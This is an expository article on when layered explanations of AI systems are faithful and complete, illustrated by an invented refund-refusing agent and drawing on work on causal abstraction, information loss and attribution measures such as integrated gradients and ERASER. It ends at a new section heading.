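# Completeness of explanations built on top of learned components

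## What a layered explanation is and when it is complete

An explanation of an AI system is layered when it is produced in several steps, each of which turns a description of the system into a simpler or more readable one. For example, an engineer may start from a log or a measurement, build a simplified model of what the system did, label its parts, and pass the result to a person or another AI system to write up. Each step is an explanation layer, and any layer can omit facts or introduce errors.

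Explanations need layers because of how present-day systems get their behaviour. People wrote the rules of the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s by hand, so these programs could print a trace of their reasoning. Preece, Harborne and colleagues (2018) recall in *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* that developers often found even these traces hard to interpret, and that end users could make little of them. A neural network produces no such trace. It is a mathematical function built from many simple arithmetic steps, and its parameters, the numbers that govern those steps, are learned from examples. ResNet, a popular image classifier, has about 50 million parameters and performs about ten billion arithmetic operations for a single picture, according to Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018) in *Explaining Explanations*.

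A language model is a neural network trained to continue a text, one word or piece of a word at a time. As it processes a text, it produces a long list of numbers, called an activation, at each stage of the computation for each position in the text. Whatever the model computes about the text has to pass through activations to reach the output. An agent is a language model inside an ordinary program that turns the model's outputs into actions, such as looking up an order or refusing a payment. Most agents therefore combine parts that people wrote with learned components, whose behaviour comes from training.

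### A refused refund

In an invented example, an online shop uses an agent to handle refund claims. A customer writes that her kettle arrived broken and asks for her money back. She gives the delivery date as 3 March, but the carrier recorded 5 March. Her English is stiff and oddly ordered because she wrote the claim in another language and translated it. The shop refuses the claim, and she asks why.

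| Part of the agent | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed program | The claim form and the order number | One block of text with the claim, the order, the carrier's record and instructions for judging fraud |
| First language model | That block of text | A verdict, "suspected fraud", and a short reason: "Stated delivery date does not match carrier record" |
| Refusal rule | The verdict alone | A refusal |
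| Log | The outputs of the earlier parts | A stored entry with the time, claim number, verdict, reason and rule applied |
| Second language model | The log entry and instructions on tone | A polite letter that gives the date mismatch as the reason |

Suppose an engineer could rerun the first language model as often as she liked, and found that it classifies the claim as fraud only when the date is wrong and the English is odd. If she corrects only the date or only the English, the model passes the claim.

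The short reason leaves out the customer's wording. The model generated that reason along with the verdict, and nothing in the agent compares it with the activations that led to the verdict. The second language model receives only the log entry, so it cannot restore the wording. A more careful shop could add layers by saving the activations, scoring how much each phrase of the claim contributed, building a simplified model of the computation, naming its parts and having a language model write up the result. The letter would then rest on better evidence, though each step could introduce its own errors.

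### True, whole and convincing

An explanation is faithful if its claims about how the system produced the behaviour are true. It is complete if it includes everything that mattered to the behaviour, for the question asked. It is plausible if a reader finds it convincing, whether or not it is true.

The shop's letter is faithful but incomplete. The date mismatch contributed, and without it the customer would have had her refund, but the wording mattered just as much. (One could object that "because of the date" suggests that nothing else counted, and that an omission can easily mislead the reader even when every statement is true.) A different letter might read: "Our system gives points for a wrong date, for unusual wording and for an expensive order, and refuses claims with too many points." This letter names everything that mattered, but it is partly false because the price of the kettle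 played no role. A customer who believed it would conclude that a cheaper kettle might have got her the refund.

Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, tested explanations with these two faults on people. They call the first property soundness ("nothing but the truth") and the second completeness ("the whole truth"). Their system recommended songs, using an ensemble of 100 decision trees for the final choice. Seventeen participants listened to their recommendations and received explanations on paper. Some explanations described the real ensemble but left out other parts of the process, while others covered more of the process but replaced the 100 trees with a single one-question tree. Participants then rated how accurate and how inclusive the explanations were, and barely distinguished the two, with ratings that differed by 1.5 points on average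 on a 21-point scale. Every participant also assumed at some stage that the system used information it did not have, such as the singer's tone of voice, although they had a full list of its inputs in front of them. The sample is small, but the results give little reason to expect that the kettle buyer would notice what her letter lacks.

Other authors make the same distinction under different names. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, separates correctness from completeness and treats plausibility as a third property, which it calls coherence. It also distinguishes two kinds of completeness. An explanation can cover the model's internal workings, or it can cover the model's outputs, meaning that it agrees with the model's predictions without describing how the model arrives at them. A list of rules that correctly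 predicted every refusal at the shop would be complete in the second sense but might have nothing to do with the computation. The word "faithfulness" also has more than one meaning. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) points out that some researchers use it for whether a model's answer sticks to what the user supplied, rather than whether an explanation fits the model's decision process.

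### Why a convincing explanation proves little

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that faithfulness and plausibility should be kept separate. They found that many authors conflated the two or never said which one they were testing. Their first example is a system with an added text generator trained on explanations written by people. This training rewards sentences that look like human reasons, whether or not they reflect what the model computed. Their second example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that she takes to be the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome there, because she acts on it and has no sign that anything is wrong.

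An explanation can help people make better decisions even if it captures nothing about how the model decided. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with a fictional system that highlights random meaningful words in the input when the model's output is correct, and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon do better because sensible-looking highlights go with correct outputs. Their improvement shows only that the highlights' plausibility was correlated with the model's accuracy.

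From this they conclude that a test of faithfulness should not involve human judgement of an explanation's quality. A person who could tell by looking whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Tests also should not reward explanations for pointing to the right answer, since a wrong decision needs explaining as much as a correct one. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) likewise notes that a language model can give a faithful explanation of its own wrong prediction. The kettle buyer is honest, so the fraud verdict is wrong, and a letter that named both the date and the wording would explain that mistake faithfully, though it would probably sound less reasonable than the letter she got.

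Jacovi and Goldberg propose measuring faithfulness in degrees rather than classing interpretations as faithful or unfaithful. An interpretation approximates the model's reasoning and loses information, so a critic can always find an input on which the two differ. With degrees, a method can be judged good enough for one task or one region of inputs and poor elsewhere. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes how to measure these degrees as an open problem, because nobody can observe the decision process directly and the indirect tests rest on different assumptions.

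### Complete for which question

*How people detect incomplete explanations* notes that people can always elaborate a causal explanation further, yet they rate some as more complete than others. It proposes that an explanation seems complete when a reader can fit it into a single mental picture, so a simple chain of causes should seem more complete than one cause with two separate effects. The shop's letter is a simple chain, in which a wrong date led to suspicion and suspicion led to refusal. If the theory is right, the letter will seem complete to the customer regardless of what it leaves out.

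Whether an explanation is complete therefore depends on the question it is meant to answer. If the customer wants to know what she could correct to get her refund, the letter is complete, since correcting the date is enough. If she wants to know whether the shop would have refused anyone who got the date wrong, the letter is incomplete, because the shop would not have refused everyone who made that mistake and it refused her because of her English. Neither letter explains why the model treats translated English as suspicious, so an engineer who asks that would have to examine the activations or the training data. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (Schuster and Boge, 2025) connects this with a view in the philosophy of science that an explanation is an answer to a why-question, and that what counts as an answer depends on the context in which the question is asked.

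An explanation is also complete only with respect to a particular part of the system. "The rule refuses every flagged claim" fully explains the refusal rule but does not explain the flag to the customer. This is easy to overlook in a layered explanation, because people can check each layer against the one beneath it and stop there. *Explingo* (2024), which uses language models to turn technical explanations into prose, defines a complete narrative as one that mentions every factor in the technical explanation, with its value and the direction of its effect. That is a sensible test of the writing step, but the shop's letter would also pass it, since the letter repeats the whole reason given in the log entry.

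Finally, someone has to set a tolerance, which is how much a factor must matter before leaving it out counts as a fault. Almost any word in the claim, including "kettle", could slightly shift the first model's internal numbers, and nobody wants a letter that lists every such word. For the customer, a reasonable rule is to include any factor that could have reversed the verdict if it had been different. An engineer looking for a bug may also want factors with much smaller effects.

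With no tolerance for error, the only complete explanation is the network itself. Gilpin and colleagues accept that one can always give a perfectly complete explanation of a neural network by revealing all its parameters and mathematical operations. The kettle buyer would then receive a file of billions of numbers. The effect of her wording would be in the file, but neither she nor the shop's engineers could read it off.

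The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) faced this problem in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile telephone operator had refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month after an automated credit assessment. The assessment company told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and an Austrian court found that this was too little for her to understand how her score came about. An expert appointed by a later court wanted her to have the mathematical formula, among other things. According to Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*, the CJEU held instead that the customer must be able to see which of her data went into the decision and how far different data would have changed the result, and that a complex formula or a detailed description of every step does not meet the duty to explain. The purpose, according to the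 court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), is to let her understand and challenge the decision. In effect, the court set both the question the explanation must answer and the tolerance. An explanation that left out a factor capable of reversing the decision would probably fail this test.

### The trade-off between interpretability and completeness

Gilpin and colleagues describe a trade-off between interpretability and completeness, because the most accurate explanations are hard for people to read and the easiest to read often have little predictive power. An interpretable explanation is simple enough for a person to understand and uses terms meaningful to that person. A complete one describes the system's operation accurately, and it is more complete the more situations it allows someone to anticipate. Their "completeness" therefore includes both truth and coverage, which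 the definitions above separate.

Gilpin and colleagues' concern is partly ethical. They consider it unethical to offer a simplified description to raise trust when users cannot understand its limits, and worse to tune the description to hide undesirable traits. A developer who relies on people's ratings of explanations may also end up with a persuasive system when she wanted a transparent one, because raters tend to prefer simpler explanations. Gilpin and colleagues recommend that a system offer descriptions at several levels of detail, and that researchers judge a method across the full range from its most readable description to its most complete.

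For some methods, one can draw that curve. LIME, a widely used tool, fits a simple linear formula to a model's behaviour near one input. An engineer can vary the number of terms in the formula and measure how often it disagrees with the model at each size. Schuster and Boge cite a formulation of the choice as minimising a weighted sum of the approximation's size and its discrepancy from the original model. The weights depend on the reader. Someone debugging the model will accept a long explanation to reduce the discrepancy, but someone deciding whether to trust a single prediction usually will not.

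It is less certain how steep the trade-off is in practice. Gilpin and colleagues observe that an explanation can aim at completeness on one critical matter, such as whether a model depends on a particular bias, and still be far easier to read than a full account. For example, a few reruns would show whether the wording of a claim affects the verdict. The song study also gives reason to doubt that the trade-off is always steep. Kulesza and colleagues expected the soundest and most complete explanations to overwhelm people, but participants who received them had three of the four highest scores for understanding the system, while those with sound but incomplete explanations had some of the lowest. This suggests that designers can cut detail too early, though the groups had four or five people each and a researcher asked about every song, so the result may not carry over to a customer skimming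 a letter.

### One explanation for several readers

Preece and colleagues start from the readers. They distinguish developers, who want to test and repair a system; theorists, who want to understand how neural networks work; ethicists, a broad group that includes policy-makers and critics concerned with fairness and accountability; and users, who must act on an output or live with it. A separate explanation for each group would be the obvious solution. They propose a single "explanation object" that holds everything, from which each reader unpacks what she needs. It has three layers:

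- Traceability ties the explanation to internal states of the model, so that it is not wholly a story made up afterwards. It serves developers and theorists.
- Justification, linked to the traceability layer, relates the input to the output in meaningful terms, for developers and users.
- Assurance, linked in turn to the justification, refers to policies or general expectations and gives users and ethicists grounds for confidence in how the system behaves overall.

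Their example is a wildlife camera that labels an animal "gorilla". The traceability layer is a map of the image regions that most influenced the decision. The justification layer names those regions to show that they are features of a gorilla. The assurance layer adds pictures of people that the system does not mislabel as gorillas. Preece and colleagues warn against simply giving the traceability layer to everyone, because such maps can be unstable. The maps may also make the system seem alien to a user or, if they look sensible, confirm what she already believed.

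*Explainable AI for Intelligence Augmentation in Multi-Domain Operations* (Preece and Cerutti, 2019) applies the same design to surveillance. Software monitoring a marketplace through security cameras detects what looks like violence, but sound recordings reveal rhythmic chanting, and together they point to a harmless local dance. The traceability layer holds the movements and sounds that stood out, the justification layer holds the inference to a dance, and the assurance layer shows that the system considered both harmless and aggressive interpretations. But recognising the dance may require a person with local knowledge, in which case part of the justification comes from outside the software and has no internal state to link to.

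Neither paper tests whether readers do better with such an explanation. The design adds links that let a doubtful reader go down a layer and check. The refund agent has nothing to put in the bottom layer. Its log begins with the verdict and a sentence that the model wrote, so a justification built on the log would link to more text. To fill the traceability layer, the shop would have had to save the activations, or at least keep the original claim and the exact model, so that someone could correct the date, smooth out the English and run the claim again. *LEx* (Singh, Cheong and colleagues, 2021) also describes a framework with layers, but its layers are grades of help for the person affected, starting with the factors behind a loan refusal, then what would have changed it, then advice on what to do.

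## How information is lost from one layer to the next

The refund agent's second language model works from a log entry that omits the customer's English, so its letter omits it too. Information theory, which measures in bits how much one thing reveals about another, has a general rule for such cases. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Identifying one of four equally likely causes takes two such answers, so the uncertainty is 2 bits. The general formula for this uncertainty, or entropy, is H(X) = −Σ p log₂ p, where X is the unknown cause and p runs over the probabilities of its possible values. The mutual information I(X; Y) is the average amount by which learning Y reduces the uncertainty about X.

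### The data-processing inequality

Let X be the cause of a decision, Y the first layer of the explanation and Z the second. Suppose that whoever produces Z works from Y alone, perhaps with some random choices. The data-processing inequality then holds:

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

If layer 2 (Z) is produced from layer 1 (Y) alone, it cannot hold more information about the cause (X) than layer 1 does. The proof uses the total information that Y and Z together give about X. This total equals I(X; Y), because Z adds nothing about X once Y is known. It is also at least I(X; Z), because adding Y to Z cannot reduce the information about X.

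A better writer at the top of the stack therefore cannot recover a fact that is missing from the log. The shop would have to get it from a lower layer that still holds it. A new layer does not have to lose information, though, since a paragraph can include every number from a table. The inequality also concerns what an ideal reader could extract, which may be far more than a real customer would understand.

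### Which distinctions a layer drops

Suppose another shop refuses claims for four equally common reasons, with one reason per refusal: odd wording (A), a wrong date (B), a missing photograph (C) or a late claim (D). The reason carries 2 bits of information. A customer wants to know only whether the reason was the wording. The answer is yes for a quarter of refusals, so it carries ¼ log₂ 4 + ¾ log₂ (4/3) = 0.811 bits.

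| What the label records | Information about the cause | Information about "was it A?" |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C or D | 2 bits | 0.811 bits |
| A, B, or "C or D" | 1.5 bits | 0.811 bits |
| "A or B", C, or D | 1.5 bits | 0.311 bits |

Which distinctions a layer loses matters more than how many bits it loses. Suppose a refusal has four equally likely causes, A to D, and the customer wants to know whether the cause was A. Merging C and D under one label loses half a bit, because half of all refusals now have two equally likely explanations, but the customer can still always tell whether the cause was A. Merging A and B also loses half a bit, and this leaves only 0.311 of the 0.811 bits needed to answer her question. A completeness score that counted bits would rate the two mergers equally, even though only the first lets her always get an answer.

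### How agreement combines

In practice, engineers often count how often a simplified model gives the same answer as the system beneath it. Suppose that a simplified model predicts whether a fraud model will flag each claim, and agrees with it on 90 claims in 100. Someone then writes a summary of the simplified model, and readers of the summary make predictions that agree with the simplified model on 90 claims in 100. How often the readers agree with the fraud model depends on where the errors fall:

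- If the two sets of ten errors do not overlap, the readers are wrong about the fraud model on 20 claims, and agreement is 80%.
- If the errors fall on the same ten claims, they cancel. With only two possible answers, a reader who contradicts a wrong prediction is right, so agreement is 100%.
- If the errors are independent, both steps are right on 81% of claims and both are wrong on 1%, which makes 82%.

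The range of possible end-to-end agreement widens with more layers. If five layers each agree 90% of the time with the one below, end-to-end agreement can be anywhere from 50% to 100%, and is about 66% if the errors are independent. The only way to find the actual agreement is to compare the top layer with the system directly.

A layer can also have a high agreement rate while carrying no information about individual claims. If the fraud model passes 90% of claims, a layer that always predicts "pass" agrees with it on 90% of them.

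### Causal abstraction

An explanation that matches all of a system's outputs may still not describe how the system computes them. Causal abstraction is a stricter standard, under which a simple causal model stands for a detailed one if interventions on the two match. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) defines a causal model as a set of variables, each with a rule for computing it from others. An intervention overrides a rule, for example by holding a variable at a chosen value.

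Let L be the detailed model and H the simple one. A map τ translates each state of L into a state of H, and a map ω translates interventions on L into interventions on H. The two models match exactly if, for every intervention i that ω can translate,

τ(Run(L with i)) = Run(H with ω(i))

An engineer therefore gets the same result whether she intervenes on L, runs it and translates the outcome, or translates the intervention, applies it to H and runs H.

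Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a puzzle about two pairs of objects. The player decides whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both contain matching objects or both contain different ones. The obvious algorithm checks each pair and compares the results. They build a small network that implements it, with four inputs, eight hidden units and one output. One hidden unit measures how far the first input exceeds the second, another measures the reverse, and neither goes below zero. The two units are equal only when the objects match, so together they represent the algorithm's variable "the first two match". Four of the hidden units don't correspond to anything in the algorithm, which is allowed because an abstraction may ignore detail as long as the interventions still agree.

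Trained networks are less neatly organized. In one that had learned this puzzle, researchers could not find a group of hidden units for each variable of the algorithm, but they did find the variables after rotating the activation space, which means describing the same activations along different axes. The usual way to test whether activations represent a variable is an interchange intervention. The engineer runs the network on one puzzle, replaces the activations that supposedly represent "the first two match" with those from a different puzzle, and checks whether the network's answer matches the algorithm's output when the same variable is swapped. The share of answers that match is the interchange intervention accuracy.

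*Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes this theory as a common language for research on the inner workings of models, so that researchers do not tell "just-so" stories unconnected to those workings. The theory has several versions, and *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) derives many of them as special cases of one definition. The differences can matter to an engineer because, as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out, exact agreement under interventions does not determine where in the detailed model each simple variable is located. A stricter version, constructive abstraction, gives each simple variable its own block of detailed variables.

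The verdict also depends on which interventions the engineer tries. The letter to the kettle buyer amounts to a one-step model in which a wrong date causes a refusal. This model matches the real one if the engineer corrects the date, but not if she corrects only the English.

### Errors in stacked abstractions

Most layers match the one below only approximately, so their errors can build up. *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* (Rischel and Weichwald, 2021) shows that, under a common measure of error, the total can be much larger than the sum of the errors at each step. In one example, two air conditioners affect the temperature of a room. One simplification drops the influence of the second air conditioner, and a further simplification drops the influence of the first as well. Rischel and Weichwald compare the models' predictions using the Kullback–Leibler divergence,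 a standard measure of how poorly one probability distribution approximates another. With both air conditioners at their top setting, the errors of the two steps are 0.22 and 0.39, but the error from the original model to the final one is 1.52, more than twice the sum. The original model gives a 39% chance of a temperature above the bottom of the scale, and the final model gives almost none. The paper also constructs cases in which each step's error is arbitrarily small while the combined error is arbitrarily large.

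The Jensen–Shannon distance avoids this. Suppose a fair coin decides which of two models generates an observation. The distance is the square root of the number of bits of information the observation provides about the coin flip. It ranges from 0, when the models are indistinguishable, to 1, when a single observation always identifies the model. It obeys the triangle inequality, so the distance between two models is never greater than the sum of their distances to a third. Further processing of the observation cannot increase the distance, because by the data-processing inequality it cannot add information about the coin flip.

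Rischel and Weichwald score an abstraction by taking each intervention on the simple model, carrying out a corresponding one on the detailed model, translating the result into the simple model's terms and measuring its distance from the simple model's prediction. The error is the largest such distance. If one abstraction has error e and the next has error e′, their combined error is at most e + e′. The air-conditioner steps have errors of 0.2 and 0.22, and their combined error is 0.37, within the limit of 0.42. Disagreement rates have the same kind of limit, so two layers with 10% disagreement each have at least 80% agreement when combined.

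The bound soon becomes loose. Five layers with an error of 0.2 each have a bound of 1, the largest possible distance, so the bound rules nothing out. The engineer also has to know how far the bottom model is from the real system. Rischel and Weichwald describe a game for estimating this, in which one player picks an intervention and tosses a coin to decide whether to carry it out in reality or simulate it. The other player sees the result and bets on whether it was real or simulated. The better she can do, the larger the model's error. Once this error has been estimated, comparisons between models are enough to limit the errors of the higher layers, without new experiments on the system.

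All this requires every layer to be a causal model with explicit translations for observations and interventions. The shop's letter is not a causal model and has no such translations. Before the bound could apply, someone would have to decide what the letter implies about every change the customer might make to her claim.

### Adjacent parts of one abstraction

The bound covers whole models stacked on top of each other, so an engineer cannot use it to check a single abstraction one segment at a time. *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning* (Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas, 2023) gives a counterexample. The detailed model has arrows from X to Y, from Y to Z and directly from X to Z, while the simple model has only the chain from X to Y to Z. The segments from X to Y and from Y to Z can both have zero error even when the combined segment from X to Z does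 not.

The refund shop shows how this happens. Suppose half of all claims are translations, and the translation tool garbles the delivery date in every one. As before, the fraud model flags a claim only if the date is wrong and the English is odd. In a simple causal model, translation causes a wrong date, and a wrong date causes a flag half of the time.

| Test | Detailed model | Simple model |
|---|---|---|
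| Translate a claim. Is the date wrong? | Always | Always |
| Put a wrong date into a random claim. Does the model flag it? | Half of the time | Half of the time |
| Translate a claim. Does the model flag it? | Always | Half of the time |

The middle row matches because half of randomly chosen claims have odd English. The simple model has no arrow from translation to the flag, so it represents the odd English as chance. When the engineer translates a claim herself, the wrong date and the odd English occur together, which the simple model does not capture. An explanation assembled from separately checked steps could have the same gap.

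Zennaro and colleagues give a similar counterexample in which changes to two variables pass separately but fail when made together. A full check therefore has to cover every pair of separate groups of variables. They estimate that the number of pairs grows roughly as 2²ⁿ for n variables in the simple model, or about a million pairs for ten variables.

All of this is consistent with Rischel and Weichwald. Zennaro and colleagues prove the same kind of limit for stacked abstractions. Under four measures of error, the combined error is at most e + e′, where e and e′ are the errors of the two steps. They add that the combined error can be smaller than the first step's alone, because a later model can cancel an earlier model's error.

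They also show that an abstraction can have zero error and still be useless. In their example, a simple model of smoking and health has an error of about 0.385 relative to a laboratory's detailed model of lung cancer. The laboratory could reduce the error to zero by choosing a model with only one possible state, which would contradict nothing but carry no information. They therefore add a measure of information loss, which translates the simple model's predictions back into detailed terms before comparing them.

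In their simulations, the two measures favoured different abstractions. In the detailed model, smokers had a 0.77 probability of a car accident. Replacing part of that model with an abstraction chosen for consistency lowered the probability to 0.34, while an abstraction chosen for low information loss gave 0.68. But the abstraction chosen for consistency did better on a coarse health index for smokers, where it matched the detailed model almost exactly and the other was off by 0.12. As with the merged labels, which layer is better depends on how the reader will use it.

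### Translations with too much freedom

When the detailed model is a neural network, researchers usually train the translation between network and algorithm, called an alignment map. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if this map can be arbitrarily complex, the test of causal abstraction rules out almost nothing. Under five assumptions, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves it. The set of possible inputs must be countable, as the set of texts is. The network must solve the task, keep different inputs distinct at every layer, be able to produce every output from every layer, and have room for the algorithm's steps in the right order. Roughly, the theorem holds because the activations still identify the input, so a powerful enough map can compute the algorithm's answer and choose activations that produce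 it.

The experiments went further than the theorem, because the test also succeeded on networks that could not do the task. In one task, a language model reads about two people, one of whom gives something away, and has to supply the recipient's name. Sutter and colleagues used Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Their non-linear maps reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy even on untrained models with random parameters. Accuracy with linear maps, which are limited to operations like rotating the activation space, followed the models' actual skill more closely and was near perfect only on the fully trained large model. Some matches failed. In the puzzle with two pairs, accuracy stayed near 50% for an algorithm that copies the first object, which Sutter and colleagues attributed to maps with too little capacity.

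They call this a dilemma because linear maps may miss information that a network encodes nonlinearly, while unrestricted maps can find nearly anything, and there is no principled way to choose a restriction between the two.

In reply, Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and keep unrestricted causal abstraction as a minimal definition of implementing an algorithm. They argue that even a contrived map gives an engineer control, because she can use it to work out which changes to the activations will produce which outputs. But a good explanation should also predict what the system does on inputs nobody has tried. For example, a child who really uses the pair-comparing algorithm on shapes and faces should manage arrows as well. One of Sutter and colleagues' own experiments supports this reply, since the map's accuracy was low when the test sentences contained names that were not in its training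 data. Engineers then have more work to do, because a high score on familiar inputs is only weak evidence for an explanation and they have to decide which new inputs are a fair test.

Restricting the maps to linear ones does not remove the problem either. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine a language model that correctly chooses "is" or "are" by whether the subject is singular or plural. They add a neuron that records whether the subject is male or female and has no connection to anything later in the model. A linear map can pick out the direction halfway between this neuron and the direction that controls the verb. If an engineer copies the value along that halfway direction from a sentence about a woman into one about a man, the difference in gender also changes the value along the verb's direction, and "is" can become "are". The test then supports the false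 claim that the model uses the subject's gender to choose the verb. They also found such features in real models, in tasks on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. They conclude that a faithful account must pass the test, but that passing does not prove an account faithful.

### Knowledge from outside the stack

An alignment map is itself a learned component, and it can supply some of the skill that researchers are looking for in the network. Sutter and colleagues noticed that even their linear maps sometimes scored higher on the task than the model did, which implies that a map may "learn the task" itself.

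A language model in the stack can supply much more. The data-processing inequality assumes that layer 2 comes only from layer 1. When a language model writes layer 2, it also draws on its training, which covered a great deal about shops, fraud checks and other AI systems. Call this knowledge K, and let X now be a fact about how the fraud model works in general, such as whether it penalises odd English. The limit becomes

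I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y, K)

where the right-hand side is what layer 1 and K reveal together. The text can then hold more information about X than layer 1 does, and the extra did not come from the system.

K is the same for every claim, so it cannot explain why one claim failed and another passed. The original inequality still holds for that question, unless the language model also receives the claim itself. But K can make a text seem well informed. Suppose a wrong date causes 80% of a shop's refusals and the log records only the word "refused". A language model that gives the date as the reason in every letter is right 80% of the time, but because its letters are all alike, they carry zero bits about which cause led to each refusal.

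A description of a model's activations can predict the model's behaviour well without being based on those activations. Suppose a language model receives a claim together with a fraud model's activations for it, and describes what the activations contain. Readers of the description predict the fraud model's verdict correctly 90% of the time. The language model may have ignored the activations and judged the claim as any fraud checker would. Experiments on language models that translate internal states or write up explanations have found text of this kind. An engineer can check for this by swapping in the activations from a different claim while keeping the original claim the same. If readers of the new description still predict the original verdict 90% of the time, their success does not depend on the activations.

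An explanation drawn from outside knowledge can even be true. The second of the shop's language models might add to its letter that fraud checks often count against people who write in a second language. The kettle buyer would then have the missing reason, but nothing in the log would support it, and the model could write the same sentence to a customer whose English had not affected the decision.

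## Measures of faithfulness and completeness

Researchers test explanations indirectly. They may check that an explanation's scores add up to the output, that the parts it cites produce the output on their own, that removing those parts changes the output, or that a reader can use the explanation to predict what the model does next. An incomplete explanation can pass any one of these tests.

Three small functions show how. Let x₁ be 1 if the delivery date on a refund claim is wrong and 0 if it is right. Let x₂ be 1 if the English is odd and 0 if it is not. A fraud model could combine the two in different ways:

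- AND, or x₁x₂, flags a claim only if both faults are present, as the kettle shop's model does.
- OR, or x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂, flags a claim if either fault is present.
- The average, (x₁ + x₂)/2, gives half a point for each fault.

All three give the kettle buyer's claim a score of 1 and a faultless claim a score of 0.

### Scores that add up

Attribution methods score each input for its contribution to an output. An obvious score is the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes with small changes in the input. But gradients can miss an input that matters. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x is the only reason the output is 1.

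Their method, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline, which is an input that represents the absence of any signal, such as a black image. It then moves in a straight line to the real input and accumulates the gradients on the way. For an input x and a baseline x′, the score of the i-th part is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

where F is the model and α is the fraction of the distance covered. These scores always add up to the change in output between the baseline and the input:

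Σᵢ IGᵢ(x) = F(x) − F(x′)

Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness. In practice, a program approximates the integral with 20 to 300 steps. Sundararajan and colleagues advise developers to check the sum and add steps if it is inaccurate.

With the kettle claim as the input and a faultless claim as the baseline, x₁ and x₂ both equal α along the line between them. The gradient of AND with respect to x₁ is x₂, which equals α and so averages ½. The gradient of OR is 1 − x₂, which also averages ½, and the gradient of the average function is ½ everywhere on the line. The gradients with respect to x₂ have the same averages.

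| Function | Scores for date and wording | Sum | Output if only the date is corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | ½ and ½ | 1 | 0 |
| OR | ½ and ½ | 1 | 1 |
| Average | ½ and ½ | 1 | ½ |

The sum is complete in every row, but three different mechanisms have identical scores. A customer who learned that the date and the wording each contributed half could not tell whether correcting the date would get her a refund.

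Two methods can also produce attributions with the same sum but divide the credit differently. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3 and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁. The Shapley–Shubik method, which switches the inputs on one at a time and averages over every order, gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues describe a preference between these answers as somewhat subjective, and they acknowledge that integrated gradients does not address interactions between inputs or the logic of the network. Additive completeness is still useful for checking that the attributions add up to the change in output, especially where the number itself matters, as in an insurance premium, but it reveals little about the mechanism that produced the output.

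### Keeping or removing the cited parts

A more direct test changes the input. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, collected seven text datasets in which people had marked the passages that support each answer, and proposed two measures of faithfulness. Let m(x) be the probability that the model assigns to its predicted answer for the text x, and let r be the words that the explanation cites:

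sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

Sufficiency measures how much probability the model loses when it sees only the cited words, so a low value is good. Comprehensiveness measures how much it loses when those words are gone, so a high value is good. Suppose that an explanation of the kettle claim cites only the wrong date:

| Function | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
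|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 1 |
| OR | 0 | 0 |
| Average | ½ | ½ |

For OR, the explanation gets a perfect sufficiency score, because a wrong date is enough for a flag. It gets the worst possible comprehensiveness score, because the odd English produces the flag without the date. For AND, the results are reversed. An engineer who runs only one of the tests will therefore accept an incomplete explanation for one of these functions. Running both also distinguishes the three mechanisms that integrated gradients scored the same.

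An explanation can pass both tests by citing the entire text, so its length needs a limit. DeYoung and colleagues either cite as many words as people marked on average, or average the results over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words. They also score a random ordering of the words for comparison. On a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, LIME had a comprehensiveness of 0.437, against 0.081 for the random ordering. Attention weights, which control how much the model draws on each word, had a comprehensiveness of 0.105, and their sufficiency of 0.583 was worse than the random ordering's 0.487. On film reviews, attention agreed better than LIME with the passages that people had marked, but LIME did better on both measures of faithfulness.

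Redundant causes are hard to detect by deleting one word at a time, because when either of two words is enough to produce an output (an OR rule), deleting only one doesn't change it. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, tested this with planted rules, so the correct explanation was known in advance. The models return probabilities for a fixed set of options instead of writing text. Delaunay used KernelSHAP, which estimates contributions by running a model on many combinations of its inputs. It recovered 57.1% to 82.1% of the interactions in OR rules when it measured changes in probability, and 89.3% to 100% when it measured changes in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)).

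When one trigger already makes a model nearly certain of an output, a second trigger can barely change the probability. If the second trigger raises it from 0.99 to 0.9999, the log-odds still double, from 4.6 to 9.2. An explanation can therefore miss a cause merely because an engineer measured the output in probability instead of log-odds.

### Three criteria for circuits

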